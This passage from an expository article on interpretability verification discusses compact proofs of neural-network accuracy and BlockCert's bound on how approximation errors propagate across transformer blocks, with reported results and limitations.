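$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is largest when the candidate answer $c$ is the correct one. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. Its weights set the rectangle's width, and its activation sets the height at one value of $\phi$.

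A Lipschitz constant turns this explanation into an error bound. ReLU splits into a linear part, which is easy to describe exactly, and an absolute-value part, whose curve has Lipschitz constant 2. At a distance $d$ from a neuron's value of $\phi$, the curve can therefore differ from the top of the rectangle by at most $2d$. With $n$ evenly spaced rectangles, one per neuron, the total error is at most $2\pi^2/n$, or about 0.15 for 128 neurons. The bound depends only on the spacing, so it holds for every pair of inputs, and computing it doesn't require running the network on any of them.

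The bound has to account for the uneven spacing of the trained network's neurons and for small mismatches in their angles. Relative to the typical size of the integral, the proved bounds on the error were between 0.48 and 0.70 for the four frequencies, while the true errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. The bound is 10 to 16 times the true error, partly because neighbouring gaps and overlaps cancel in ways that Yip and colleagues couldn't compute efficiently. It is still below 1, where they would consider it uninformative. It covers only the error of the MLP's approximation, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the whole model.

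In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy for networks with one hidden layer that combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The method builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then compares it with the trained one. If the idealised network scores the correct answer 5 higher than any other, and replacing it with the trained network can shrink that lead by at most 3, the trained network must also be correct. This is the same argument as the margin certificate, with the difference between two networks in place of a perturbation. A symmetry in the explanation makes the idealised network's margin the same for every input, so a single run is enough to establish it.

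On 100 trained networks, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half, and the average guarantee was 50.4%. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where the proof failed didn't fit the explanation. They identified two deviations from it, and the average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55 networks that showed neither.

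An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a guarantee of 0% in every case. Its proponents had tested it by intervening on the network, and the results seemed consistent with it. But Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network for which that explanation can't be true, so the proof was the more demanding test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but an empty one is weaker evidence against it because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the proof may only have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

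### How errors grow from block to block

Language models have many layers, so an explanation of one layer passes its error on to the next. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, gives a theorem for this situation. Suppose someone replaces each block of a transformer (an attention layer and an MLP with their residual connections) with a substitute whose output is never more than $\varepsilon_i$ from the original's. Let $e_i$ be the distance between the two models' activations before block $i$. If the block and its substitute have Lipschitz constant $L_i$, then

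$$e_{i+1} \le L_i e_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The block magnifies the existing error by at most $L_i$, and the substitute adds its own. Over $n$ blocks, the final error is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\varepsilon_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{n-1}L_j.$$

Andric checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. With 12 blocks and an error of 0.001 in each, the limit depends heavily on $L$.

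| Lipschitz constant of every block | Limit on the final error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.012 |
| 1.5 | 0.257 |
| 2 | 4.095 |

When $L = 2$, the first block's error alone can grow to 2.048. An ordinary residual connection around a 1-Lipschitz layer can have a Lipschitz constant of 2.

### What the BlockCert certificates cover

For each block, BlockCert produces a substitute in a simple, explicit format and a file that records the substitute's errors on a set of prompts. The file also contains cryptographic hashes, so anyone can confirm that they have the same weights and recompute the errors. A block passes if, among other conditions, the substitute's output is within 0.01 of the original's for at least 94% of tokens.

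In every experiment, Andric made the substitutes by copying the original weights into the new format without simplifying them, so the errors come only from numerical differences between two programs. The experiments therefore test the bookkeeping, but not whether a person's explanation of a block is accurate enough.

On the first block of GPT-2 small, with two prompts, the average error was about $2\times10^{-7}$. Across the 22 blocks of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the share of tokens within 0.01 ranged from about 94.5% to 100%. The perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of a complete copy of TinyLlama differed from the original's by 0.00006 on a value of 253. Three blocks of Llama 3.2 3B also passed.

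The theorem requires the error limits to hold for every input, but Andric measured them on at most ten prompts (251 tokens) for TinyLlama. Lean has verified that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for these models. On the measured prompts, the theorem adds little, because running both models gives the final difference directly. Andric therefore calls the certificates empirical and says they give no guarantee for unseen inputs.

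The Lipschitz constants are partly proved. Andric reports them for five blocks of TinyLlama:

- For the MLPs, a verifier based on linear relaxation proved constants between about 1,100 and 1,900, but only within a ball of radius 1.
- For attention, the constants are between about 100 and 570 and come from the spectral norms of the weights. The paper doesn't show how they account for changes in the attention weights, which leave dot-product attention without a global constant, so they may be too small.

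Combining the two gives a constant between 160,000 and 600,000 per block. Even if the attention constants are right, these figures apply only to tiny changes. Attention in the first block could magnify a change more than 500 times, so a change larger than about 0.002 might move the MLP's input out of the ball. The copied model's activations differed from the original's by up to 2.13, far more than that. If all 22 blocks had a constant of 100,000, the theorem's bound would multiply the first block's error by $10^{105}$.

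The measured growth is much smaller. In one experiment, Andric scaled down the output of the MLP in block 15 to make TinyLlama refuse harmful requests more often. The edit changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the final hidden state by up to 42.23. The six blocks after it therefore increased the difference about tenfold, or by a factor of roughly 1.5 per block. Lipschitz constants of 100,000 per block would allow those six blocks to increase it by a factor of $10^{30}$.

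### From local explanations to a global one

Even a growth factor of 1.5 per block can make the limit on the final error large. If every block of a 22-block model had an error of 0.001 and a constant of 1.5, that limit would be about 15. Substitutes that people can understand also have much larger errors than copies, which is why Ameisen and colleagues had to add their transcoder's errors back for each prompt.

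Faithful explanations of single blocks therefore add up to a faithful explanation of the model only if the later blocks can magnify the explanations' errors by no more than a limited amount. One option is to train the model with that limit, as Newhouse and colleagues did, though small bounds made their language models much less accurate. The other is to show that the later blocks are insensitive to errors in the directions that occur. This would require knowing an error's direction as well as its size. Researchers can't assume that the direction will be harmless, because the errors of sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 tended to lie along sensitive directions.
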